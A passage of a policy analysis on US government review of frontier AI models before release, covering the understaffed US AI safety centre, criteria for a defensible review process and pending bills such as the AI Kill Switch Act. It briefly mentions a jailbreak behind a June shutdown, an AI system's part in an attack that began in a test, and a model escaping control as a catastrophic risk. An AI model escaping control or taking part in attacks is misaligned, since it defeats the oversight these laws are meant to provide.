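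Five months later the centre had still not resumed publication. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November) described a small division without a permanent leader. The White House had removed one director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute was filling in. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

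Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but if the White House also decides which models may go on sale, testers who report to it can't act as a check on that decision.

The centre receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to the Associated Press, or a little over a sixth according to Transformer. The British institute found several of the vulnerabilities listed in the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, while the cards credit none to the American centre. The cards may understate the centre's work, because it can share findings privately. A House bill would give the centre a legal basis and $20 million a year. The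 bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

More money would not solve every problem, because there is still no standard way to test AI agents. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct will miss any serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

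Other agencies have weaknesses too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to set up the review, has lost a third of its staff. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which was to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thinks that Trump, by appointing Clayton, treated model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions, at the expense of privacy and consumer protection.

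### What a defensible process would need

Most of the objections above concern unchecked discretion, so a law that limited that discretion could answer many of them. A defensible process would need authority from Congress, public criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Of these, the US process has only a partial deadline.

A binding permit system would need authority from Congress, because a president can't create one alone. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly stop any attempt that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department based its June order on export control law, but it used a power over foreign access to end everyone's access. A process based on an executive order is also easy to remove. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

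The criteria for review should be public, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one. It can't do that while the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished. The government could publish a compute threshold as a first screen and list the dangerous abilities that lead to a full review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, regards the order's benchmark as a basis for a workable mandatory system. That is right about measurement, but companies would still need to know roughly what the benchmark measures.

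Government review needs a deadline. The order sets 30 days but doesn't specify what happens if the agencies haven't finished or still object. De Mooy wants the release to go ahead unless the government invokes a legal power and explains why. That is sensible for a hosted model, because an understaffed agency could otherwise block a product by doing nothing. For published weights, the default should be to wait, for a limited time, until a judge has heard any objection. In both cases, the review period should start only when the company has given the reviewers everything they need.

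The government should choose from a short list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited release, and explain its choice to the company in writing. It can remove secrets from the version it publishes. Published reasons make favouritism easier to detect, because anyone can compare how the government treated two companies with similar models. The order doesn't require the government to give reasons, and the Brennan Center calls the concerns behind the June controls "vaguely specified".

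**Appeal.** Companies need a way to appeal because testers make mistakes and may lack evidence the company has. The order states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company can still sue over other government actions, as Anthropic successfully did over the "supply chain risk" label, but an ordinary lawsuit can easily take longer than a 30-day review. An appeal has to be faster, which probably means giving a judge with a security clearance a few days to rule.

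A government that reviews models should also protect the information it collects. The Congressional Research Service warns that a government store of model details and threat information would attract attackers.

### How pending bills would change it

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put government power over frontier models on a legal footing.

| Proposal | What the government could do | Limits on that power |
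|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act, introduced 10 November | Review covered models before release, and generally make release depend on following the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30; release allowed if the government misses its deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Covers only very large systems; incidents during structured tests don't count |
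| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a federal judge to halt a model | Only for specified, near-term catastrophic risks |

The American AI Security Act, from Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to requiring approval of each release. It would give the review authority from Congress and a real deadline, and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons and to models that a company has substantially modified. Companies would need a quick way to contest the NSA's recommendations, which would otherwise work as orders.

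A review under this bill could take up to 60 days, almost as long as the 63 days between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Reviews of successive models would often overlap, so the NSA would need enough testers to run several at once. If Congress didn't pay for those testers, models would go on sale when the deadline passed, with their reviews unfinished.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department stop a system after something goes wrong. Defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill might not have applied to that attack, which began in a test. It also covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the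 previous year. Read literally, that excludes a new model unless it counts as part of an older product.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go to court to block a model, instead of having it review each release. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model could foreseeably and soon cause harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and no other agency could suspend the model.

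These limits would protect companies against a political vendetta. They would probably also have prevented the June shutdown, because a jailbreak that exposed one usable flaw is weak evidence of a billion-dollar risk. Outsiders can't judge whether preventing the shutdown would have been good, because the government hasn't disclosed enough to show how dangerous the jailbreak was. The standard is so high that the government might not have enough evidence to win until an attack had begun.

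In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government. A law that limits the president's discretion over releases will need his signature unless about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate join Democrats to override a veto.
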